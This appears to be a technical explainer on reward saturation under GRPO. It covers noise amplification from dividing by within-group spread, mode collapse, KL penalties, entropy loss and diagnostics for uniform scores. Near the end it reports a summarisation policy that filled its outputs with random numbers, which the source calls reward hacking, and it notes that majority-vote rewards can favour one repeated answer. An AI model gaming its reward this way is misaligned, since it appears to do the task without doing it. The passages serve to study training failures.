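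Fractional scores can differ by less than the noise. The same paper, from October 2026, trains models to answer Reddit users who ask for recommendations, such as a film to watch. Several people have usually replied to each request, and one of the rewards tested scores a title by the share of those people who named it. A title named by one of 40 people scores 0.025. If one of eight sampled lists has such a title at a given position and the others score zero there, GRPO gives that list an advantage of 2.61, compared with 2.65 if all 40 people had named the title.

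A Llama-3.2-3B run with this reward broke down, with the KL divergence from the reference model rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The researchers describe the amplification result as a worst case, not a typical outcome. When they also controlled the length of the lists, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally on the same reward and did as well as with a 0/1 reward. Since both the model and the length control differed, these runs do not show how much the division contributed to the breakdown.

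Small penalties can have the same effect as small votes. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that inspect very large images, considers a group of 12 correct answers, one of which is penalized because the model zoomed in once more than necessary. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty is. A wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers gets only −1. The calculation does not depend on images, so a slight length penalty on text would have the same effect.

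A real difference in scores can also have too much influence on the update. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi et al., 2026) trains language models on prompts with up to six constraints that software can check, and scores each answer by the fraction it satisfies. If seven answers satisfy all six constraints and the eighth breaks one, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had broken all six. The method limits the advantages with a smooth cap. It improves strict constraint satisfaction by up to 5.0% on Llama-3.2-3B, but it also changes the sampling temperatures, the baseline and the KL penalty, so the cap may not account for all of the gain. A cap can reduce an error's effect on the update, but it doesn't change the direction of that effect.

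Wang's ALFWorld runs are the clearest evidence from text experiments that the division itself can cause severe damage. Like the other text experiments here that compare normalizations, they used rule-based rewards, so they don't measure how much damage the division does with an ordinary learned reward model or a judge.

### Reasons to keep the division

A small difference in score can be important. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets one more than the others scores only 0.05 higher, even if that criterion is the one the policy most needs to learn. Without division by the group's standard deviation, a prompt with gaps of 0.6 would have 12 times as much influence as this one, and the policy could learn very slowly from the smaller gap.

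Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this argument mathematically in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Gradient ascent can safely take larger steps where curvature is low, meaning that the slope changes slowly as the parameters move. For pass/fail scores and a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected score is at most proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps to low-variance prompts, where they are safer.

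The proof assumes exact gradients and exactly known variances, so it does not cover noise in the scores. In practice, a larger step on a near-uniform group also amplifies the scorer's errors.

Their experiments do use sampled answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, dividing by each group's spread worked better than dividing by the batch's spread or not dividing. By step 300, training accuracy was higher with group division than with no division, by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 points on harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model on a training set it could already mostly solve, the three methods were indistinguishable over three runs.

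Other text results are mixed. In the recommendation study, dividing by the group's spread instead of the batch's spread raised the 2-billion-parameter model's recall (the share of people's suggestions that the model's list included) by 0.58 points with the fractional reward and 0.69 points with the 0/1 reward. For larger models, the choice made little difference with the 0/1 reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several normalizations on GSM8K with a model of about a billion parameters. Average accuracies after 80 steps ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%, and a variant without the division was slightly ahead.

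In the ALFWorld study, the policy trained without the division also did better when there was no prediction reward. It succeeded in 57.9% of 140 games in a final test, compared with 42.9% for a policy trained with the division from the same random seed. Every run included the small penalty for invalid actions, which the division would enlarge whenever all attempts failed, so this result may be another case of the same problem.

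### Remedies and their costs

The table shows the best answer's advantage under five methods, in the wide and narrow groups from the first example. For the batch method, the batch contains only these two groups.

| Method | Scores 0.2 to 0.8 | Scores 0.5002 to 0.5008 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's spread | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Do not divide | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| Divide by the batch's spread | 1.90 | 0.0019 |
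| Divide by the group's spread or 0.1, whichever is larger | 1.34 | 0.003 |
| Use win rates and divide by their spread | 1.34 | 1.34 |

**Removing the division.** *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO (2025), short for "GRPO Done Right", drops the division and corrects a length normalization that diluted the penalty on long wrong answers. For pass/fail scores, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that the update is then proportional to the spread squared instead of the spread. If the contrast between right and wrong answers is the same in both groups, a group with one success in eight would have 44% as much weight as an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO.

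Removing the division also changes the balance between the advantages and the KL penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle trajectories, notes that scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the advantages. Without the division, the same KL coefficient has more influence and can suppress learning. The paper restores the balance by multiplying all the advantages by a constant.

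In *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), Dr. GRPO did about as well as GRPO on three of four tasks, but on FrozenLake, a navigation game, its success rate was 23.2%, compared with 70.9% for GRPO. Dr. GRPO also changes the length normalization, so the missing division by the spread may not be the cause. Dividing by the spread can also affect where training ends. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), where the reward favors diverse answers, it shifted the predicted final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction at two group sizes.

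**Dividing by the batch's spread** preserves the ratio between any two advantages in the batch, so a tiny gap on one prompt stays tiny next to a large gap on another. It also makes the update depend less on the raw scale of the scores. However, it protects against noise only while some groups have real differences. If the scorer saturates on every prompt and the batch's spread measures only differences within groups, that spread shrinks too, and dividing by it scales the noise back up to full size. Removing the division doesn't fully prevent this, because the Adam optimizer rescales the gradient of the whole batch.

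**Setting a minimum spread.** *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which trains models to plan tasks on mobile phones, sets a minimum for the divisor. This minimum is the standard deviation of pass/fail results at a chosen success rate, for example 0.3 at 90%. Small differences in efficiency between successful attempts then have only a small effect. For a noisy judge, the minimum should be well above the spread that noise alone produces, but setting it too high also weakens the effect of real differences.

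**Filtering out groups with low spread.** *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. If the share is 90% and eight prompts have variances of 0.20, 0.15, 0.11, 0.03, 0.005, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001, it would train on only the first three. This would discard the fourth, which may contain a useful difference.

Across four tasks, filtering raised GRPO's average peak success rate by 3.7 points, although it lowered the rate on FrozenLake by 3.0 points. It also cut the time per step by 26–41% in experiments on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Filtering's advantage disappeared when the researchers made FrozenLake's outcomes mostly random. The variance then came largely from luck, so a wide spread in scores no longer indicated useful differences between attempts.

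*Range-GRPO* (2026) estimates an interval for each answer's score and gives less weight to comparisons that involve wide intervals. This addresses noise more directly than a rule based on the spread of scores, but it needs labelled answers to calibrate the intervals.

Another approach is to make the scores more accurate. In *GRRM*, grading translations together reduced the share of perfect scores and also improved the ranking. On human-labelled and other external tests, Gemini-2.5-Pro ordered 70.1% of pairs correctly with joint grading and 56.2% with separate grading. Part of this gain comes from breaking ties, which count as errors when one translation is better.

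Joint grading also adapts to the group, so when the translations are close in quality, minor differences of style affect the scores. That is useful if the differences matter to readers, but GRPO will train on them as strongly as on serious mistranslations in another group even if they don't.

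## Whether uniform scores make the answers themselves uniform

Mode collapse means that a policy's answers to a prompt have become nearly the same text or the same idea. A collapsed model asked for a joke about coffee in ten separate conversations may tell the same joke each time. Reinforcement learning often narrows a policy's answers in this way, and one explanation is that flat rewards cause it. Exactly equal scores cannot narrow a policy on their own, but very small score differences can. A policy can also narrow when its best answers score equally and other answers score lower. Narrowing can in turn make scores uniform, because answers that are all alike usually get the same score.

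### Four cases

Uniform scores and uniform texts can occur together or separately.

| Eight answers to one prompt | Group | Mode collapse? | Effect of the scores under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different poems, all scored 0.6 | uniform | no | none |
| The same poem each time, all scored 0.6 | uniform | yes | none |
| The same joke in different words | depends on the scorer | yes | none, or a push toward one wording |
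| Nearly identical poems, scored 0.79 to 0.81 by a noisy judge | near-uniform | yes | full-sized advantages based on error |

The first two groups produce the same update, so the advantages do not show whether the texts vary. In the joke example, a scorer that responds to wording could even give widely different scores to versions of the same joke. The policy would learn to tell that joke better, but no advantage would favour a different one.

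When sampled texts are nearly identical, noise in their scores harms training less than the size of the advantages suggests. If a judge scores two word-for-word copies of a poem 0.79 and 0.81, their normalized advantages are −1 and +1. The resulting updates apply to the same tokens in the same context, so they cancel. If the poems differ in one word, the updates cancel up to that word, and the policy mainly learns to prefer one word over the other.

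### The argument and its missing step

The argument that flat rewards cause mode collapse has four steps:

1. The scorer gives the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write.
2. A policy that writes only one of these answers therefore scores as well as a policy that writes all of them.
3. The score gives the policy no reason to keep its variety.
4. The policy therefore settles on one answer.

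The first three statements can all be true without the fourth, because equal scores produce zero advantages and so don't make the policy's answers less varied. A policy that writes one answer 60% of the time and another 40% keeps that split.

With a KL penalty, flat rewards have the opposite effect. If every answer scores c, the expected score is c whatever the policy does, and the objective becomes

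c − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

When every answer gets the same score, the RLHF objective with a KL penalty is largest when the policy equals the reference model. If the policy has already narrowed, training therefore moves it back toward the reference model, which usually writes more varied answers. Mode collapse requires something that favours some answers over others.

### Ties among the best answers

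The goal of maximising the score may itself make answers uniform. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) examines this goal without a KL penalty. If one answer has the highest score, the best policy produces that answer every time. This would be true even if the score captured human preferences perfectly and the policy had explored every possible answer. If several answers tie for the highest score, a best policy produces only those, in any proportions. If all possible answers tie, every policy is equally good, including the one that training started with.

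The update rule can favour one of two answers with the same score, as long as worse answers exist. Suppose a policy writes right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. The right answers score 1 and the wrong one scores 0, so the mean is 0.5. If each answer has its own logit, the expected change in that logit is proportional to the answer's probability times its score's distance from the mean. This is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, so A gains more because the policy samples it more often.

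If training follows these updates in very small steps, A reaches 85% and B falls to 14% by the time the wrong answer is down to 0.6%. By then, A's share of the right answers has grown from 60% to 86%, although A and B always had the same score. Groups that contain wrong answers cause this change. As the wrong answer disappears, more groups become uniform and the change slows down. Dividing by the within-group spread, as GRPO does, affects only how fast the change happens. An update rule that corrected for how often the policy samples each answer would keep the ratio of A to B at 3 to 2.

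In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to generate a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number received a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else received 0. Across a range of KL strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a policy that gave only one of the two numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the starting model already preferred.

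GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the objective's optimum, which never raises a less likely answer relative to an equally good one. But that optimum also preserves the starting model's odds between 1 and 2. If the starting model favoured 1 only moderately, the optimum alone does not explain why 2 disappeared, and the more frequent sampling of 1 probably contributed.

### What a KL penalty allows

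The KL-regularised optimum, introduced earlier with the transformed rewards, multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score / β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. For any two answers,

new odds = reference odds × exp(score gap / β)

Suppose the reference model splits 60/40 between two answers. If both answers score the same, the split stays 60/40 at every β. The table shows how the 40% answer's probability changes if it scores slightly higher.

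| β | Equal scores | 0.01 higher | 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40.2% | 42.4% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 42.4% | 64.4% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 52.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.001 | 40% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

A weak penalty can turn a trivial advantage into mode collapse. With β at 0.02, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is about 10⁴³.

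Saturation alone makes uniform answers less likely, because smaller score gaps keep the optimum closer to the reference model. GRPO removes this effect by dividing the scores by their spread. For large groups, this has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by the spread. If the spread is 0.01, a β of 0.02 acts like a β of 0.0002, and a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰ instead of 1.65. The spread also shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, which weakens the penalty further. Only ε and the growing share of uniform groups limit this concentration.

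*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and an answer that unlikely would never be sampled in practice.

Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, causes the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's loss of variety to the usual direction, reverse KL, which has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution with several. GX-Chen and colleagues had argued the year before that this reputation comes from fitting distributions with restricted shapes, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible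 enough to match both peaks, so the scores, the reference model and β determine whether the optimum has one peak or several. Their experiments support this, since ordinary training lost variety with either direction.

Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model for three passes over 10,000 chat prompts, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, with standard errors of about 0.25. An embedding-based measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in word sequences rose. The further training thus had little effect on the number of distinct kinds of answer, perhaps because Qwen3-1.7B had already lost much of its variety in earlier post-training.

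### Minority preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a related condition called preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In preference collapse, the policy almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the first about 0.04 higher. A policy that maximises this score without a penalty gives the majority's answer every time. With a KL penalty weighted by β = 0.02 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the policy gives the majority's answer 88% of the time.

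A larger β does not solve the problem if the reference model strongly favours one answer. With β at 1, the policy's odds are the reference odds times the odds of human preference. Suppose the reference model favours one answer 99 to 1, while people prefer the other 70 to 30. The policy then gives the answer people prefer a probability of only 2.3%. This can happen even when the reward model is perfectly accurate and the scores clearly differ, so preference collapse does not depend on saturation.

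Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that differences in length partly explain this, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token. If each extra token has a probability of one half, 20 extra tokens make a text about a million times less likely. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model favors one opinion over another. A long answer may be far less likely than a short one even if the policy expresses both opinions equally often, because many different long texts can express the same opinion.

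Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(score). If all scores were equal, the best policy would write every possible text equally often, including gibberish. OPT-1.3B trained this way did not produce natural text. Its output had a perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. A revised version applies the bonus only to texts that are reasonably likely under the reference model. It reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

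### Preference data that favour typical text

People may also prefer familiar wording, so a reward model can break ties between equally good answers in favour of the most predictable one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the score as

score = true quality + α · log(reference model's probability) + noise

They tested it on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so a difference in helpfulness had to come from something else. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

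Substituting this score into the KL-regularised optimum gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to the reference model's probability raised to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent γ is 6.7, and a 60/40 split becomes 94/6. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If the bias depends on the average log-probability per token and the answers are 200 tokens long, the exponent is 1 + 0.57/(200 × 0.1), or about 1.03, and the split hardly changes. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

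In this account, the answers are equally good but receive different scores. A scorer that gave them all the same score would leave the reference model's variety intact. A nearly saturated scorer is more likely to reduce that variety. If it no longer responds to quality but still slightly favours typical wording, GRPO scales that slight preference up into full-sized advantages that consistently favour such wording. This is the most plausible way for nearly uniform scores to produce uniform answers, although the experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* do not test it.

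Those experiments instead test whether a collapsed model can still produce varied answers. The method asks the model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet gave each state a probability close to its frequency in a large pretraining corpus. Mode collapse on one prompt therefore does not mean that the model has lost the other answers.

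### Updates on noise

If scores are random and unrelated to the text, each answer is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, so no answer gains on average. Individual updates still move the policy, and from an even split between two answers, a step in either direction makes the split less even. If chance takes the policy to a 95/5 split, 66% of groups of eight contain only the common answer. In those groups the updates from identical texts cancel, so noise can leave the policy in this narrow state for a long time. Reaching it is also slow, because a hundred random steps typically move the policy only about as far as ten steps in a consistent direction.

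Details of the algorithm can make even random rewards change a policy in a consistent direction. GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by about 20% since the policy last sampled answers. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while the limit for a token at 90% would be 108%, which it can never reach. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on purely random rewards and averaged three runs per setting. The upper limit still lowered the policy's entropy, and the lower limit raised it.

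Rounding can have a similar effect. Many training systems round log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before comparing the new policy with the old one. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the ratio of the two probabilities too large on average, because the exponential function magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which reduces entropy. A developer could easily mistake this for an effect of the scores. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes the problem.

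### Entropy loss with widely spread scores

The largest set of measurements comes from runs that excluded uniform groups. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. They sampled eight answers per prompt, set the KL penalty to zero, and discarded every prompt whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. Each remaining group therefore had a within-group spread of at least 0.33.

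Token entropy still collapsed. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in performance. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Informative scores were therefore enough to narrow these policies.

The mechanism depends on which answers the scores favour. Petrenko and colleagues give a simplified version:

change in entropy ∝ −average of (advantage × relative log-probability × probability)

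The relative log-probability is positive for choices that are more likely than usual and negative for rare ones. Reinforcing a likely choice makes the policy more certain, and reinforcing a rare one makes it less certain. In a 60/40 split, rewarding the 60% answer lowers entropy at once, while rewarding the 40% answer raises it until the split is even. If all the advantages are zero, the formula gives no change in entropy, which again contradicts the argument from flat rewards.

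Pretrained models are often right when they are confident, so high probability and high advantage tend to go together. Cui and colleagues found that this relationship stayed mostly positive throughout training. Petrenko and colleagues add that RLOO can lose entropy when the starting model already tends to favour high-scoring answers, even if every update uses fresh samples.

Some of this loss is desirable. A policy that has learned that 7 × 8 is 56 should be certain of it. Cui and colleagues found that performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve within each run,

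R = −a · exp(H) + b

with a and b fitted to the model and data. When entropy reaches zero, the curve predicts a ceiling of b − a. The fit was close, but it describes runs that did nothing to control entropy and does not prove that the entropy loss caused the plateau. Both could result from the policy having learned what it could from the data.

Cui and colleagues ran a better test of cause by limiting the updates on tokens that had both high probability and high advantage. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software they used, this raised average scores over GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Preserving entropy seems to help, at least on reasoning problems. These experiments scored answers with checkers and measured uncertainty about the next token, so they are weaker evidence on whether a policy trained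 on a reward model repeats the same ideas.

### From similar answers to similar scores

Conversely, uniform answers produce uniform scores as long as the scorer is consistent. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The score was minus the number of characters by which a summary missed that length. Each group had eight completions, and β was 0.001.

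Before the run had covered 1% of the data, the policy was filling every completion to the 256-token limit with random numbers. The completions all had the same length in characters, as they would if each token were a single digit. At 256 characters, each would score −236, while an ordinary 100-character summary would score −80. But no group contained an ordinary summary, so the scores within each group were identical and every advantage was zero.

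The KL penalty was then the only source of gradient. The divergence from the reference model, which had risen sharply, fell quickly and stayed at about 0.05. Adam rescales gradients, which may explain why such a small KL coefficient had a rapid effect. But the policy did not return fully to the reference model. If 0.05 is an average per token, it totals about 13 over 256 tokens, so a typical completion was still several hundred thousand times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

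The texts in this run differed, since the numbers were random, but they were alike in the only property the scorer measured. A rubric can fail in the same way if a policy learns one essay structure that satisfies every criterion. The run is less informative about how the policy reached this state, because the score penalised long completions from the start. Mukherjee calls the result reward hacking, but the policy ended with a very poor score, so it may instead have become unstable.

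### When the two effects form a loop

The two effects can occur in sequence. When one kind of answer scores higher, the policy produces more of it, and the answers in each group become more alike. Their scores then become equal, and the advantages disappear. This normally ends the sequence, because a uniform group adds no further push toward the favoured answer. But the policy also stays where it is, since a better alternative can be reinforced only if it appears in a group. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that also concludes that lost diversity leaves fewer gradients for further training.

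The narrowing continues only if something keeps rewarding it as the answers become more alike. A judge that consistently scores typical wording slightly higher can do this under GRPO, because dividing by the spread of the group's scores keeps the advantages large until the scores are almost exactly equal.

Some developers use majority voting to train models on problems without known answers. This method rewards similarity directly, because an answer scores 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. If five of eight solutions give 12 and three give 15, GRPO assigns +0.77 to each 12 and −1.29 to each 15, regardless of which is correct. Training raises agreement until all eight solutions give the same answer, and then the scores are uniform. The easiest way for the model to reach agreement may be to give the same final answer to every problem.

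*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses this by excluding the final answer's tokens from both the reward-driven update and the KL penalty. The policy can then increase agreement only by changing its reasoning. The paper claims to prove that this prevents collapse, because collapsed reasoning would incur a KL penalty that grows with its length. The proof assumes that collapse changes a fixed fraction of the reasoning tokens. The method makes collapse harder, but the proof does not rule out a policy that writes normal reasoning and inserts the agreed answer in its last sentence, which would incur only a small penalty.

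### What can break the loop

A more precise scorer does not help once the answers are the same, because there are no differences to score. The policy first has to produce different answers. Higher sampling temperatures and hints, described earlier for uniform groups, can make this happen. Asking the policy for several answers with their probabilities could also bring back alternatives, but it would then be training on text written under a different prompt.

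Whether a KL penalty helps keep answers varied depends on how the algorithm applies it. In Hugging Face's RLOO, the penalty is part of each score. Eight identical texts have identical penalties, so subtracting the mean score of the others cancels the penalty, and the group does not pull the model toward the reference model. GRPO computes the penalty's gradient separately for each token and can still lower the probability of a text that has become too common. Many recent reasoning runs don't use a KL penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), for example, omits it because earlier work found that it made little difference to reasoning or harmed it.

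Other methods change the objective so that tied answers keep similar probabilities. The one proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), chooses the good answer in a batch that the reference model finds most likely and uses it as an anchor. Every other answer above a score threshold gets the anchor's score plus

β · log(anchor's reference probability / this answer's reference probability)

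In the 60/40 example with β at 0.02, a bonus of only 0.008 for the less likely answer makes the optimum 50/50. In the experiment with random integers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On the chat prompts, MARA averaged 4.14 or 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 3.88 for RLOO. Only the larger gain clearly exceeds the standard errors.

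MARA relies on the scorer to identify good answers. If a saturated judge gives full marks to a strange, faulty answer, that answer gets a larger bonus than a good ordinary one, because the reference model assigns it a lower probability. Long answers also tend to get larger bonuses than short ones.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Common outcomes then earn less, and the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would end at 53% and 47%, whereas a KL penalty with β = 0.02 would give the first outcome 99% if both started equally likely. Equal rewards would spread the policy evenly over the outcomes. Outcomes therefore need a sensible definition, such as the final answer, because treating each whole text as an outcome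 would favour gibberish.

A more common approach is to slow the loss of entropy before groups become uniform. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists several such methods, including the asymmetric clip from *DAPO*, which raises the upper limit so that rare tokens with positive advantages can gain more probability. With *DAPO*'s proposed values, a token's probability can rise by 28% but fall by only 20% before clipping takes effect. Petrenko and colleagues automatically adjust either the clipping limits or the advantages to keep entropy near a target.

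They also found that a policy's entropy throughout a run predicted its accuracy better than its final entropy did. Runs that differed only in the last steps performed about equally well. If most of the entropy is lost in the first few hundred steps, as in the runs by Cui and colleagues, a developer who waits for uniform scores before intervening will be too late to prevent most of the loss.

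## How to detect uniform scores and uniform answers

The average reward does not reveal any of these conditions, since an average of 0.5, for example, is compatible with almost any share of uniform groups. The loss does not reveal them either. Von Csefalvay (2026) points out in *The post-training instrument cluster* that it can fall simply because the advantages are shrinking. With one update per batch and no KL penalty, the loss stays close to zero anyway, because the advantages in each group sum to zero.

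A developer needs to know how spread out the scores in a group are, how much of that spread is noise, and how much the answers differ.

### Measures of the scores

Within-group spread, the standard deviation σ of one group's scores, is the most direct measure. Two others count ties. In the form Zhang and colleagues use, for a batch of N groups of G completions each,

share of uniform groups = number of groups whose scores are all equal / N

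pairwise tie rate = average over groups of (tied pairs / all pairs), where a group has G(G − 1)/2 pairs

Some papers report the complement of the first measure. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models, defines it as the share of prompts whose scores have nonzero variance.

A developer can also count the distinct scores in a group and measure the share of scores at the top of the scale. The table shows these measures for a batch of four small groups, scored from 0 to 1.

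| Scores | Spread | Uniform? | Tied pairs | Distinct scores | Share at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.433 | no | 50% | 2 | 75% |
| 0.911, 0.912, 0.913, 0.914 | 0.0011 | no | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.224 | no | 0% | 4 | 0% |

Only the spread distinguishes the last two groups. The third group may well come from a saturated scorer, but none of its scores is exactly 1, so tracking the share of scores above a cutoff such as 0.9 is also useful.

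The number of distinct scores is informative only within a group. In Kim (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, one judge, GPT-5.4 nano, gave 1,144 scores across the whole dataset, with 47 different values. By one simple formula, 1 − 47/1,144, the scores were 96% redundant, yet only 7.8% of the pairs for the same input tied. If the set of possible scores is fixed, that formula approaches 100% as the dataset grows, whatever the tie rate.

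The last score measure is the share of the total variance that lies within prompts:

within-prompt share = average of σ² / (average of σ² + variance of the group means)

The within-prompt share of the variance is 62% for the batch in the table. Landesberg found a low share, only 26%, in GPT-5's scores. Small groups make the estimate slightly too low, because chance differences between the samples add to the variance of the group means. Multiplying the share by G/(G − 1) corrects this.

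Uniform groups should be split into all-correct and all-wrong, because a rising share of all-correct groups can be a sign of success. None of these measures detects reward collapse, which leaves the scores within each group well separated. Under reward collapse, the spread of scores is nearly the same for different kinds of prompts.

### What training libraries log

The current documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, lists the metric `frac_reward_zero_std`, the fraction of samples whose prompt has a reward standard deviation of zero. According to the documentation, a standard deviation of zero implies little diversity for that prompt. The scores are identical in that case, but the texts may still differ.

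TRL also logs `reward_std`. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described it as the average standard deviation within groups, but the current version describes it as the standard deviation over the full batch, which includes differences between prompts. If half of the prompts get only ones and the other half only zeros, the average standard deviation within groups is 0, but the standard deviation over the batch is 0.5, the highest possible value.

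Von Csefalvay calls within-group spread the most important metric for GRPO and provides code that warns when `reward_std` falls below 0.05. The code treats `reward_std` as a within-group measure, so with the change to a batch-wide definition, the warning might never appear, even if every group were uniform. The threshold also depends on the reward scale, since a spread of 0.05 is modest on a scale from 0 to 1 but trivial on a scale from 0 to 100.

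verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation for a library that trains image generators, lists both the average within-group spread and the share of groups with zero spread. It says that a share persistently above 0.5 indicates saturation or badly chosen task difficulty, and that the average spread usually declines before the share of uniform groups jumps. With pass/fail scores there is less of a delay. In groups of eight, raising every prompt's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the expected spread from 0.46 to 0.34 and raises the share of uniform groups from 0.8% to 17%. With a continuous reward model, the average spread may be the only warning, because exact ties may never become common.

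RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists the reward and the largest, average and smallest advantage in the batch as its rollout metrics. These are little help in detecting uniform groups, because GRPO's advantages average zero by construction and a single mixed group can keep the largest advantage high while every other group is uniform.

Dynamic sampling discards uniform groups, so a count taken afterwards is always zero. A small length penalty or a KL penalty inside the reward can make the rewards in an otherwise uniform group differ without adding any information about quality. It is therefore safest to log each scorer's raw output before any filtering or penalties. Logging the scorers separately also shows which part of a combined reward has stopped varying. Von Csefalvay describes a common case in which every answer soon meets the format requirement while correctness still varies.

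### The Advantage Collapse Rate as a predictor

He and colleagues turned the share of uniform groups into a named diagnostic, the Advantage Collapse Rate:

rate = number of groups with σ < 0.000001 / N

The threshold is slightly above zero because rounding error can leave a tiny nonzero spread even when all the scores are equal. The measurement and the calculation of AVSPO's virtual scores together took about 0.003 seconds of a 28-second training step. A moving average is more useful than the rate from a single batch, which is only a rough estimate. With 64 groups and a true rate of 40%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

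To test whether the rate predicts results, He and colleagues trained 245 policies, one for each combination of five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. They averaged the rate over the first 100 steps of each run and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500. The best-fitting line was

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × rate

with an R² of 0.617, meaning that the line accounts for about 62% of the variation in accuracy between runs. A run with a rate of 0.5 would finish about 3 points below one with a rate of 0.4.

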